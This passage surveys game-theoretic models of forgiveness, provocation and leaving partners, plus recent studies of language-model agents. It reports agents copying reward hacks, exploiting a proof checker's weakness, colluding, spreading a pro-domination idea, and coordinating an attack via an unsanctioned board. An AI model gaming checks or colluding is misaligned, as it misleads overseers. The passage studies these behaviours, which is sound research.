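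The best remedy also depends on the other players. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) reports that generosity is highly effective among players that have not adapted to errors, while contrition restores cooperation faster among players that have adapted.

### How a provoker exploits forgiveness

The limit of one third assumes a partner that cares only about its own score. A hostile agent can use the same forgiveness to do harm. The table shows the average points per round for each agent when this provoker defects every other round and its partner forgives at different rates.

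| Partner's forgiveness rate | Provoker | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (strict tit-for-tat) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1/3 | 3.0 | 2.17 |
| 1/2 | 3.25 | 2.0 |

The provoker and its partner would each get 3 points a round by cooperating. Against strict tit-for-tat, provocation lowers both their scores by half a point a round. If the partner instead forgives a third of defections, the provoker scores as much as it would by cooperating, and the provoker scores more than that if the partner forgives half. A forgiveness rate that is safe against free-riders can therefore let a hostile member harm its partner without lowering its own score.

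The provoker can also build up trust first. TRANQUILIZER, another program in Axelrod's second tournament, cooperates for the first dozen or two dozen rounds, then starts to defect occasionally, and defects more often if the other player lets it. It never defects in more than a quarter of the rounds. A partner that kept cooperating at that rate of defection would average 2.25 points per round, the same as two strict tit-for-tat players end up with when they occasionally make mistakes.

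Strict retaliation has a different weakness. A third member can start a feud between A and B by making one of A's cooperative moves look like a defection to B, and the feud then continues without the third member's involvement. Generous players would return to cooperating after about two defections. Axelrod concludes that the right amount of forgiveness depends on whether feuds or exploiters are the greater danger. None of these players can leave a partner, though leaving would stop the exploitation without starting a feud.

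### Populations that learn to forgive

So far, somebody has chosen each player's rate of forgiveness. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) studies whether selfish agents can find a good rate by themselves. Each of the 2,500 simulated agents has two adjustable numbers: reciprocity, the chance that it cooperates after the other player cooperated, and forgiveness, the chance that it cooperates after the other player defected. At every step, all the agents play each other, and each shifts its two numbers in the direction that would most improve its own average score. Its learning rate determines how far it shifts them.

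In this version of the game, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 0.5 and raises the other player's by 1. A player gains from cooperating only if the partner's reciprocity exceeds its forgiveness by more than 0.5. For example, if a partner is 80 percentage points more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection, each act of cooperation loses the player 0.5 and brings back 0.8 on average. A player doesn't gain by cooperating with a partner that always cooperates or one that always defects, because neither reacts to what the player does.

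The agents start with random strategies, most of which react too little to make cooperation worthwhile, so all the agents become less cooperative. What happens next depends on whether they all learn at the same speed.

When the learning rates vary widely, the fast learners soon become unconditional defectors, while the slow ones have barely changed. The slow learners then meet little except defection, so they gain by forgiving less. Their response to cooperation hardly affects their scores, so it stays almost the same, and they end up close to tit-for-tat. Once there are enough of them, the other agents do better by cooperating, and reciprocity spreads. Forgiveness then raises scores too, and agents come to forgive about half of all defections. This is the generous tit-for-tat of the previous calculation, with a higher limit on forgiveness because the payoffs are different.

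When all the agents learn at the same rate, the most reciprocal ones lose too much of their reciprocity as forgiveness declines, and the whole population ends up defecting. Wolfe and Plotkin confirmed that this early phase is decisive by switching the learning rates once forgiveness had vanished. Populations that started with varied rates still became generous after a switch to a sufficiently low uniform rate, while those that started with uniform rates still ended in defection after a switch to varied ones.

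Varied learning rates also help populations recover from a shock. Wolfe and Plotkin ran 500 simulations with varied rates and 500 with uniform rates. In each, they took a population that had settled on generous tit-for-tat and shifted the strategies of a random share of the agents in random directions. Every population with varied rates returned to generous tit-for-tat, and none with uniform rates did. Wolfe and Plotkin also proved why for shocks that make all the agents slightly too forgiving. If the agents share a learning rate that is not too high, everyone gains by cooperating less, so they all become less cooperative together until no reciprocal agents remain to reverse the decline. If rates vary, the slow learners are still reciprocal after the fast ones have become less cooperative, and they bring the fast ones back to cooperation.

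Varied learning rates helped, and so did small random changes to the agents' strategies, which led a uniform population to generosity. In populations of ten, close to the size used in many experiments with language-model agents, chance often determined the outcome.

The shocks in these simulations were also brief, and the agents they disrupted kept learning like the rest. The result therefore concerns resilience to brief shocks, not robustness to a member that keeps attacking. In this model, an agent that always defected and never learned would constantly give all the others reason to forgive less.

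### Settling a conflict by backing down

Animals in the 1973 model could not tell a Hawk from a Bully before a fight. Scheutz and Schermerhorn (2003) gave simple agents that ability in *The Role of Social Control Systems in Conflict Resolution*. Their agents search for food in SimWorld, a simulated two-dimensional environment. When two agents come too close, each decides whether to fight or retreat. Fighting uses energy, and the encounter continues until at least one agent retreats.

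Each agent has a disposition between 0 (fearful) and 1 (aggressive). For "asocial" agents, this number is the probability that they will fight. "Social" agents also sense their opponent's disposition, and are more likely to fight if the opponent is less aggressive than they are and more likely to retreat if it is more aggressive. Scheutz and Schermerhorn added "timid" agents, which always retreat, and "aggressive" agents, which always fight. They started each mixed population with 20 agents of each of two types and counted the survivors after about 30 generations, averaged over 40 runs.

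| Mixed population | Average survivors |
|---|---|
| Social and asocial | 31.2 social, 19.2 asocial |
| Timid and aggressive | timid nearly as many as on their own, about 3 aggressive |
| Timid with social or asocial | no timid |
| Aggressive with social or asocial | about 1 aggressive |

Always fighting was a poor strategy everywhere. Even in groups of only their own type, aggressive agents had only about a third as many survivors as the other types, probably because their fights ended only when one of them died. Always retreating worked well against aggressive agents but failed against any opponent that sometimes fought, much as Mouse does well against Hawk and badly against Bully.

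The social agents' advantage is less secure. They finished ahead of the asocial agents in 24 of the 40 runs, and in five runs fewer than ten of them survived. All-social populations did about as well as all-asocial ones, although Scheutz and Schermerhorn had expected them to do better. Peaceful settlements also have a drawback for the less aggressive agent, which usually gives up the food.

The agents in SimWorld also cannot lie about their dispositions. Maynard Smith and Price argued that if animals learn to avoid reckless fighters, others benefit from faking recklessness, and their opponents then benefit from calling the bluff. An agent that can send any message can easily fake a threat. Maynard Smith and Price's example of a signal that an animal cannot fake is the dark fluid that runs down a bull elephant's face during musth, a period of heightened aggression when other elephants avoid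 him.

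## How misconduct spreads by example

Misconduct can also spread without a quarrel, when an agent sees another member break a rule, sees or guesses that the offender gained by it, and does the same. At the lake, where catches are public, a member that sees a neighbour take and keep 30 tons learns that over-fishers gain and that nobody stops them. The copier has no grievance, so the forgiveness and contrition that end a feud do not help.

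### When one example becomes many

How far an example spreads depends on how many agents see it each day (c), the chance that an agent that sees it copies it (p), and how many days it stays visible (d). While most agents are still honest, each offender produces on average

R = c × p × d

new offenders. If R is below 1, each generation of copies is smaller than the last, and one offender leads to 1 / (1 − R) offenders in total, counting the first. If R is above 1, the misconduct can grow until few honest agents are left to copy it. Epidemiologists use the same threshold for diseases.

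Suppose 200 agents share a record of finished work. Each entry stays up for four days, and five agents, chosen at random, read it each day. If one reader in forty copies a cheat, each cheater leads to an average of R = 5 × 0.025 × 4 = 0.5 new cheaters, and a single cheat produces an average of two cheaters in total, including the first. If one reader in ten copies it, R is 2, and the number of new cheaters at first doubles with each generation. The standard epidemic equation, z = 1 − e^(−Rz), gives the share z of agents that end up cheating if the spread takes off. For R = 2, it is about 80%, or 160 agents. Deleting entries after one day would lower R from 2 to 0.5 without changing any agent.

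This model treats the chance of copying as fixed, but it also depends on how well honest work pays. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, derive a threshold that takes this into account. Their agents write programs after reading k earlier submissions that passed an automatic check. Let θ be the chance that an agent cheats after reading exactly one cheat among the k, and u the chance that it succeeds when it has read none. Then

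R = k × θ / u

The success rate u matters because honest solutions also enter the pool and crowd out the cheating ones. If an agent reads five submissions and θ is 10%, R is about 0.6 on easy tasks, where u is 80%, but 2 on hard tasks, where u is 25%. Cheating would therefore stay contained on the easy tasks and grow on the hard ones, even though the agents are equally willing to cheat on both.

Hu and colleagues trained two small models until they cheated, then gave those models' work to other models as examples. With ten examples from the small model that induced more cheating, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. A low rate may only mean that a model failed to make the cheat work. When GPT-5.5 could read the checker's error messages and try again, it cheated in about a quarter of the tasks it had failed at first.

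The cheating could continue among agents that had never seen the trained cheater's work. Hu and colleagues passed submissions along chains of agents in which only the first saw that work. Over the full set of tasks, honest solutions diluted the cheats. On hard tasks, however, cheating persisted in several chains and increased among agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the code gained more comments presenting the cheat as legitimate.

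### Seventeen experiments on copied cheating

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six commercial models, fixing each experiment's design and predictions in advance. Every agent received a programming problem with one wrong test, which every correct program failed. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the wrong test pass anyway.

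The reported total of 20,111 agents counts each agent once for every round it played. About 16,000 of these ran on one model, gpt-5.6-luna, and the results below are for that model unless another is named.

Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record, which showed each teammate's code from the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. In the first round, 33% cheated even though the record was still empty. The cause was one sentence in the team instructions, which explained that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when their instructions included this sentence, and only 4 of 68 team members cheated when theirs left it out.

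Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a later experiment, Vaid planted zero to three accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | No cheats | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

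Claude Opus 5.5 never copied, and it reported the wrong test in all 84 cases. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, however, an older Claude model had copied more often than any other model.

Rejecting a cheat gave only partial protection. When Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Most agents also copied a cheat that was marked in the record as rejected from the start. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. That experiment had no comparison group with an empty record, so some of the 59 might have cheated anyway.

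Warnings worked better, provided they came early. With one cheater among six teammates and no labels in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest agent in the team chat reduced the number of cheating agents to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But if the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% after the same warning about an unlabelled cheat. A message from the cheater recommending its method made no difference.

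Agents carried the habit of cheating over to new tasks, but mainly when they kept their memory of the first task. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated if they had seen an accepted cheat in the first record, compared with 32% if the first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Replacing an agent or clearing its conversation may therefore remove most of the effect.

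Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code. On the first of two problems, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share at that point was only 12%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others cheated 2% of the time. On the second problem, nobody cheated in any of 3,055 submissions.

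### What these experiments establish about cause

The experiment with planted records is strong evidence that the example itself causes the cheating. Vaid gave identical agents the same task and changed one feature of the record at a time, so differences between the agents cannot explain the result.

It is harder to tell what an agent takes from the example. An accepted cheat gives the agent both permission to cheat and a method that works on a task where every honest program fails. Agents often mentioned the acceptance when explaining their reasoning, and the audit line shows that approval matters. But removing the labels from the record only reduced copying from 81 to 74 of 84 agents, so the method probably matters a good deal too.

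The networks are weaker evidence. Each had 191 agents that were free to choose, and the 11% that cheated in the first round amounts to 21 agents. The planted cheater had only six neighbours, so at least 15 of the 21 cannot have copied it. Some may have cheated because they saw honest code fail. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, and none cheated when the record was empty. The rise to 30% therefore includes both agents that copied others and agents that thought of cheating independently. It also comes from one programming problem and only four networks. Each network, like each simulated town, is closer to one observation than to many.

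In every experiment, an honest agent had to accept a visible failure. Hu and colleagues' reasoning implies that cheating spreads most easily in this setting, because agents have no examples of honest success to follow instead. The 94% figure is probably too high for work that honest agents can finish.

### A hundred agents and a shared library

In *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026), Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe an outbreak of cheating that nobody had deliberately introduced. The researchers asked 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical conjectures, some unsolved, and told them not to cheat (figures from Clark, *Import AI 472*). The agents could post on a public board, message one another and read a shared library that automatically published every proof the checker accepted.

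After 57 minutes, the agents had solved 37 problems honestly. Then one agent discovered a weakness in the automatic checker. Within 27 minutes, that agent and others had used the weakness to get the remaining 34 marked as solved.

| Group | Share of agents |
|---|---|
| Cheated without hesitation | 9% |
| Refused at first, then cheated | 5% |
| Refused and objected | 24% |
| Never noticed | 62% |

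Of the 38 agents that noticed the cheating, 14 (37%) joined in. This is well below the rates in Vaid's teams, but the run ended because the problems ran out, so more agents might have joined in later. Just 14 cheaters used up almost half of the problems.

The five agents that started cheating had two reasons to do so. They saw false proofs enter the library without any penalty and concluded that the threat in their instructions was a bluff. They also lost work, because each problem closed as soon as any agent submitted an accepted proof, and a cheater could close a problem that an honest agent had spent a long time on.

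The objectors warned their peers, posted on the public board, proposed repairs and filed complaints, and one stopped work in protest, but the cheating continued. Nobody read the complaints during the run, and the agents had no way to dispute a proof or remove it from the library. They also had no juries or sanctions for cheating, which might have stopped the spread. The library kept displaying the false proofs as successes. Vaid's results suggest that the warnings also came too late, because the checker had already accepted the cheat.

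According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the behaviour appeared again in independent runs. The exact percentages, however, come from a single run.

Agents can also build their own communication channels. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents under evaluation used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examine the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

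### Misconduct that needs company

Some kinds of misconduct benefit an agent only if enough others take part. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had eight agents decide in each of three rounds whether to collude. If the number of colluders reached a threshold, each colluder's capital grew by, for example, 20%. Otherwise, it fell by 20%. Agents that refused kept what they had. After each round, every agent saw all the choices and the result.

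With these payoffs, colluding is worthwhile on average if it is more likely to succeed than fail. The table shows what this requires if an agent expects each of the other seven to collude with the same probability.

| Colluders needed | Break-even probability for each of the others |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9% |
| 4 | 36% |
| 6 | 64% |
| 8 | 91% |

Han and colleagues trained some of the agents not to collude. With a threshold of four, one training method reduced the collusion rate from 76.8% to 57.1%, and another reduced it to 35.7%, almost exactly the break-even point. Near that point, the result of the first round can push a group toward collusion or away from it. In one group trained with the second method, five agents colluded in the first round and succeeded. Seven colluded in the second round and all eight in the third.

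Overall, collusion increased over the rounds when the threshold for success was two or four colluders. When it was six or eight, early attempts failed, which warned the other agents, and collusion often fell almost to zero. A single disruptive member can therefore start this kind of misconduct only if success requires few partners. A coordinated group could meet a higher threshold at once.

The training made the agents less likely to collude, but they still responded to evidence that collusion was profitable. The experiment is small, however. All three percentages are multiples of 1/56, which suggests that each came from seven groups of eight agents. The agents could also see that colluding had become profitable, so the result does not show whether they were imitating one another or just responding to the incentive.

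### Toxic replies on Chirper.ai

Chirper.ai is a social network whose members are all AI agents. People write a description of each agent, and the agent then posts and comments by itself. In *Harm in AI-Driven Societies* (2026), Coppolillo, Luceri and Ferrara studied about 8 million English posts and comments from the platform. They scored each text with an automatic classifier and counted the top 10% as toxic.

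Agents were more likely to write toxic comments after toxic posts than after other posts, and agents that had answered more posts were more likely to have written a toxic comment. The number of toxic posts an agent had answered alone predicted with 87% accuracy whether it ever wrote a toxic comment, while guessing "yes" every time would have been 61% accurate. About 68% of the agents that wrote toxic comments had descriptions that did not ask for toxicity.

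These figures would arise whether or not agents pick up toxicity from one another. An agent with a constant 2% chance of writing a toxic comment has a 95% chance of writing at least one in 150 comments, even if it learns nothing from what it reads. Coppolillo and colleagues could observe only the posts that agents chose to answer, so agents inclined to be toxic may have sought out toxic posts. A toxic reply to a toxic post may also be retaliation against its author rather than imitation.

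They also found that the more often an agent answered toxic posts with toxic comments, the smaller the share of its toxicity that was unprovoked. This is partly arithmetic, because each extra toxic reply to a toxic post raises the rate of toxic replies and lowers the unprovoked share. If toxicity spread mainly between connected agents, it should also cluster in the network. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) found weaker segregation by toxicity among such agents than in human networks.

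Most of the content came from older models, mainly Nous-Capybara and GPT-3.5-Turbo. An experiment that randomizes which posts an agent sees, as Vaid did with the shared record, would be a much better test.

### Persuasion and stubborn minorities

A bad example can spread even if the offender doesn't try to convert anyone, but agents can also try to persuade others directly. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) put one agent with a cause to promote into a team of six working on software. They refined the agent's instructions over many generations to make the idea as contagious as possible. Harmless causes, such as whale welfare, spread more easily than harmful ones. The idea that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. A brief warning in an agent's instructions made it almost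 immune.

A stubborn minority can convert other agents without a profitable example or an argument, by leaving them worse off when they disagree. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, paired agents at random and had each choose one of two names. Both gained 100 points if they chose the same name and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent remembered only its last few rounds, usually five. Once everyone used the same name, the researchers added "committed" agents that always used the other one, and measured how many it took to convert the rest.

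Populations usually favoured one name, even when individual agents had shown no preference at the start. The number of committed agents needed to overturn a name depended on which name it was.

| Model | Population | To overturn the favoured name | To overturn the other name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 | 5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 | 11 |

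Where the share needed was zero, the population gave up the less favoured name without any pressure. In the other cases it ranged from 2% to 67%, so there is no general tipping point, even in this simple game.

An agent that knew what everyone was doing would keep the old name until half of its partners used the new one, but these agents know only what their recent partners did. With five committed agents in a population of 24, an ordinary agent has about a 7% chance that at least three of its last five partners were committed. If it then switches, the other agents encounter the new name more often. A committed minority can therefore win well before it reaches half of the population, though a single committed agent usually achieves nothing. In contrast, a single accepted cheat was enough to convert most of Vaid's agents.

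The two processes also call for different responses. Hiding the example or making it unprofitable helps against copying. Neither would work against a committed minority, because its members gain nothing by holding out and the others change only to avoid mismatches. Limiting the minority's size, or how often its members interact with other agents, would help.

Removing the minority may come too late. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeatedly showed agents the opinions of all the others and asked them to choose between two positions. If m is the lead of position A, from −1 to 1, an agent's chance of choosing A is close to

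½ × (1 + tanh[β × (m + h)])

where β measures how strongly agents follow the majority and h measures their own preference for A. If β is 1 or less, the population always returns to the position it prefers. If β is larger and h is small, a majority for the other position can sustain itself, because each agent sees the rest supporting it.

De Marzo and colleagues added stubborn agents to a population of 50 and later withdrew them. On a question about gender, 35 stubborn agents changed the majority view, and the change lasted after they left. Those 35 made up 41% of the enlarged group, although the researchers describe such attacks as the work of small numbers of agents. On a question about energy sources, the population returned to its original view after the stubborn agents left, even though there had been 225 of them.

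## When leaving a hostile partner pays

The players in Axelrod's tournaments could not leave a partner. An agent that can disengage from a provoker has three ways to do so.

A member can leave a hostile partner by ending the relationship and finding another partner. Leaving helps only if another partner is available and the hostile one cannot follow. For example, when members fish in the same lake, one that stops dealing with an over-fisher still shares the fish with it.

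An agent can refuse in advance to partner with one that has already caused trouble. To do this, it must remember past partners, and offenders must be unable to change their names.

An agent can also ignore the provocation and stay with the same partner. This is sensible only if the provocation does little harm when unanswered. Ignoring an insult does no harm, but a player that keeps cooperating with a constant defector earns 0 points in every round.

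### When leaving beats punishing

Suppose A cooperates, B defects, and B will keep defecting whatever A does. The payoffs are still 5, 3, 1 and 0, and after each round A has a 0.9 chance of playing another. If the next round takes place, A can expect to play ten rounds, counting that one, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 10. If A stays and punishes B by defecting too, it gets 1 point a round, for an expected total of 10.

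If A leaves, it draws a new partner at random. Let p be the share of cooperators among the available partners, and V the total that A can expect after leaving. With probability p, the new partner cooperates, and the two earn 3 points each for ten rounds, or 30. With probability 1 − p, the new partner defects. A then gets 0 for that round and, if the game continues, leaves again and is back where it started. So

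V = 30p + (1 − p) × 0.9 × V

which gives

V = 30p / (0.1 + 0.9p)

Leaving is better than punishing if V is more than 10, which simplifies to 21p > 1, or p above about 0.05. The threshold is low because A wastes only one round on a bad new partner but can keep a good one for ten.

Finding a partner usually costs something, such as the time it takes to explain a half-finished job to a new agent. If each search costs 5 points, the formula becomes

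V = (30p − 5) / (0.1 + 0.9p)

and V exceeds 10 only if p is above 6/21, or about 0.29.

| Cooperators among available partners | Leave, free search | Leave, search costs 5 | Stay and punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.3 | −24.1 | 10 |
| 10% | 15.8 | −10.5 | 10 |
| 24% | 22.8 | 7.0 | 10 |
| 50% | 27.3 | 18.2 | 10 |

The last column assumes that B never backs down. If one round of punishment made B cooperate again, staying would be worth 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28 points, more than any other figure in the table. Maynard Smith and Price similarly found that hitting back is worthwhile against Bullies, which back down, but not against Hawks. With free search and 24% cooperators, A should leave unless it thinks B is at least 71% likely to back down.

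### Why the available partners are worse than average

The share p is usually lower than the share of cooperators in the population, because cooperators that find each other stop looking.

In a hypothetical population of 1,000 agents, half always cooperate and leave any partner that defects, and the other half always defect. In each round, a tenth of the pairs end for outside reasons, and new agents of the same types replace their members. A pair of cooperators therefore lasts ten rounds on average, while every other pair breaks up after one.

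If p is the share of cooperators among the agents looking for a partner, then a share p² of those agents are cooperators that find another cooperator. Each of them is present for ten rounds instead of one. For every agent looking, the population therefore contains 1 + 9p² agents in all, of which p + 9p² are cooperators. Half the population cooperates, so

(p + 9p²) / (1 + 9p²) = 1/2

or 9p² + 2p − 1 = 0, and p is about 0.24.

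| At the start of a round | Cooperators | Defectors |
|---|---|---|
| Staying with a partner | 342 | 0 |
| Looking for a partner | 158 | 500 |

Of the 158 searching cooperators, 38 meet another cooperator and 120 meet a defector. An agent that overlooks how often searchers meet defectors will leave too readily. If A loses 5 points by searching and assumes that half of the available partners cooperate, it expects 18.2 points from leaving. But it will average 7.0, less than it would get by staying and punishing.

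The same effect hurts the defectors, since they mostly meet one another. A defector averages 0.24 × 5 + 0.76 × 1 = 1.96 points a round, whereas it would average 3 if it met the whole population at random. Cooperators average 2.28, because in any round 380 of the 500 are paired with another cooperator. Defectors therefore earn less than cooperators on average, even though a defector outscores every cooperator it meets.

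### Exit as the only defence

Vanberg and Congleton (1992), in *Rationality, Morality, and Exit*, tested leaving in a simulated contest like Axelrod's. Their "moral program" never defects, and it leaves as soon as its partner defects. It competed successfully against a variety of programs, including tit-for-tat. Leaving also offers a way back to cooperation. In *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mor and Rosenschein give the example of GRIM, a strategy that responds to one defection by defecting forever. After a single lapse, a player stuck with GRIM can only defect too, unless it can start again with someone else. Their proof that opting out is beneficial requires a new partner to be available immediately, which they concede is unrealistic.

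Most early studies combined exit with other mechanisms that support cooperation, so it was unclear how much exit contributed. *Leave and let leave* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Vega-Redondo, 2014) studied exit without those mechanisms. Each agent always cooperates or always defects, and its strategy also sets whether it stays after a partner cooperates and whether it stays after a partner defects. This gives eight possible strategies, and those that earn more spread. The paper calls leaving in response to a partner's behaviour "conditional dissociation". The strategy that cooperates and leaves only defectors is essentially the Walk Away rule that Aktipis studied in a spatial setting in 2004.

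Exit alone sustained cooperation if the agents lived long enough. In simulations with 400 agents and slightly different payoffs (4 for exploiting a cooperator instead of 5), cooperation almost vanished when agents lived for five rounds on average. When they lived for 50 rounds on average, cooperation developed from every starting point, even a population of defectors. With an average life of 20 rounds, populations could settle into either state and sometimes switched between them.

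One run with long-lived agents began with naive cooperators that never left a partner. Defectors spread by exploiting them, but then ran out of victims. Cooperators that left defectors took over, because they escaped quickly and then stayed with each other.

Izquierdo and colleagues derive a formula for when cooperators that leave defectors earn more than defectors do. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a 0.9 chance that a pair survives each round, these cooperators earn more when they make up between 11% and 76% of the population, or between 7% and 40% of the agents looking for partners. If they start below 11%, they die out. Above that, the population moves towards a stable mix in which about a quarter of the agents defect. Defectors survive because the fewer of them there are, the more easily each one finds a new cooperator to exploit. *Opting out against defection leads to stable coexistence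 with cooperation* (2016) reports such a mix from an experiment.

This balance holds only among the eight strategies. A newcomer can invade the defectors' share by defecting in the first round, staying only if its partner also defected, and cooperating from then on. This works because it turns a meeting between two defectors into a lasting partnership. Izquierdo and colleagues prove that no mix of strategies can resist every possible sequence of newcomers if lives are long and any strategy is allowed. The same is true of the ordinary repeated game.

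*Repeated prisoner's dilemma with errors and option to leave* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Boyd, 2025) allows more complex behaviour. Players can cooperate, defect or leave after each of the four possible outcomes of a round, which gives 162 strategies, and they sometimes make mistakes. When outside events rarely broke up partnerships, the option to leave made cooperation more common and more robust. With moderate rates of error and experimentation, strategies that never leave, including tit-for-tat, almost disappeared.

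An agent may also have nobody else to go to. In Khodarinova and Webb's *Putting the Prisoner's Dilemma in Context*, a player that leaves lives alone for the rest of the game on a fixed income. Suppose that this income is 2 points a round and the chance of another round is again 0.9. An exploited cooperator can then expect 20 points if it leaves, against 10 if it stays and punishes. A defector that exploits a cooperator once and lives alone after its victim leaves can expect 5 + 18 = 23 points, less than the 30 it would have earned by cooperating. A higher income from living alone helps the victim, but it also helps the defector. Above about 2.8 points a round, exploiting a partner once and then living alone earns more than cooperating, and above 3 points everyone does best alone.

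### Leaving after a mistake

So far, A has known that B is a defector. If B may have defected by mistake, A risks leaving a good partner. Let q be the chance that B is a cooperator that made a mistake. If A cooperates once more and leaves only if B defects again, its prospects are the same as with a new partner, except that q replaces p. When search is free, A should stay if q is greater than p, meaning that B is more likely than a stranger to be a cooperator. A search cost makes staying worthwhile at lower values of q.

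Suppose cooperators defect by mistake in one round out of a hundred and 24% of available partners are cooperators. If a new partner defects in the first round, the chance that it is a cooperator is only about 0.3%, so A should leave. If the partner has cooperated before, it cannot be a constant defector, and A should give it another chance.

A hostile member can exploit this rule by cooperating until it has earned some trust, as TRANQUILIZER did. Even then, A may not gain much by leaving. If the partner defects in a quarter of the rounds and A keeps cooperating, A averages 2.25 points a round, or 22.5 over ten rounds. Leaving is worth almost exactly the same when 24% of the available partners cooperate.

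These sums hold only if A can see clearly what B did. Gaudeul, Crosetto and Riener (2015), in *Of the stability of partnerships when individuals have outside options*, ran an experiment in which partners could only imperfectly observe each other's contributions to a joint project, and concluded that allowing exit is inefficient. A departure is also poor evidence of who was at fault. Hauk and Nagel (2000), in *Choice of Partners in Multiple Two-Person Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, found that people who intended to defect were more likely to try to avoid a match than those who intended to cooperate.

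If a partner defected by mistake, an agent loses less by leaving briefly than by leaving permanently. Chen, Zhou and Wang (2022), in *Evolutionary dynamics in repeated optional games*, simulated groups of three whose members could contribute to a common fund (cooperate), contribute nothing (defect), or sit out a round on a fixed income and rejoin later. Players earned more by sitting out than in a round where everyone defected, but less than in one where everyone cooperated. The population began with players who always defected, yet cooperation rose to about 94%.

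The most successful strategies responded to a defection with a short sequence of defecting and sitting out, then resumed cooperating within three rounds. They made up less than 1% of the possible strategies but dominated the population more than 96% of the time. When Chen and colleagues removed them, cooperation fell to about 72%. These strategies combine disengagement with retaliation, so the result does not show that sitting out alone would have been enough.

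### Quit-for-tat and roving

People behave much as these models suggest. *Core-periphery Segregation in Evolving Prisoner's Dilemma Networks* (Sohn, Choi and Ahn, 2012) reports an experiment in which 150 volunteers in Seoul played the prisoner's dilemma for money, in four groups of 35 to 40. In each of 20 rounds, a player could propose a game to as many as twenty others. Two players met only if each had proposed to the other, and a player could cooperate with one partner while defecting against another. Each extra partner cost more than the last. Players saw how every recent partner had behaved over the past three rounds, so they could refuse a game in advance as well as leave a partner.

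Cooperators mostly played a strategy called "quit-for-tat", in which they kept partners that cooperated and left those that defected. Defectors often left even partners that had just cooperated with them. As a result, some relationships lasted much longer than others.

| What the two players did | Chance that they played again in the next round |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 96% |
| One cooperated, one defected | 21% |
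| Both defected | 14% |

The cooperators gradually formed a dense core, with the defectors scattered around its edge. Defectors sent more proposals than cooperators but had fewer accepted. They earned more in the early rounds and less later. Cooperation rose over most of the experiment, whereas it usually declines when people have fixed partners. In the last round it dropped to 21%, because players with no rounds left lose nothing when a partner leaves.

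Detailed figures from Sohn and colleagues show that cooperators sometimes gave defectors a second chance, although the paper describes them as unforgiving. In the sessions where partners were cheaper, players who cooperated with everyone proposed again to at most 27% of defecting partners in each of the first six rounds. Later they did so about half the time, perhaps because they already had enough good partners to take the risk. Some early defectors later tried to cooperate, but they often could not find cooperative partners because many cooperators already had all the partners they wanted.

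The experiment had no comparison group in which players could not leave. The defectors also played for money, so their low earnings gave them a reason to change, which a member intent on harm would not have.

### The provoker's next victim

The main objection to leaving is that it passes the problem on. The provoker can find another victim and no longer risks punishment from the last one. The population of 500 cooperators and 500 defectors shows how much this matters. In the middle column below, nobody can leave, and cooperators punish a defecting partner from the second round until the pair ends.

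| | Nobody can leave | Cooperators leave defectors |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators exploited by a new partner, per round | 25 | 120 |
| Cooperators' average points per round | 1.95 | 2.28 |
| Defectors' average points per round | 1.20 | 1.96 |

Exit helps cooperators, but it helps defectors more. This weakens deterrence, because cooperators' advantage over defectors shrinks from 0.75 to 0.32 points a round.

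When cooperators leave hostile partners, there are more victims, but each loses less. A cooperator that leaves earns 3 points less than it would with a cooperative partner, but only once. One that stays loses 3 points in the first round and 2 in every round after that. Leaving reduces the cooperators' total losses from 525 points a round to 360. This benefit depends on a low search penalty, since at 5 points a search the 120 victims would lose another 600 points finding new partners.

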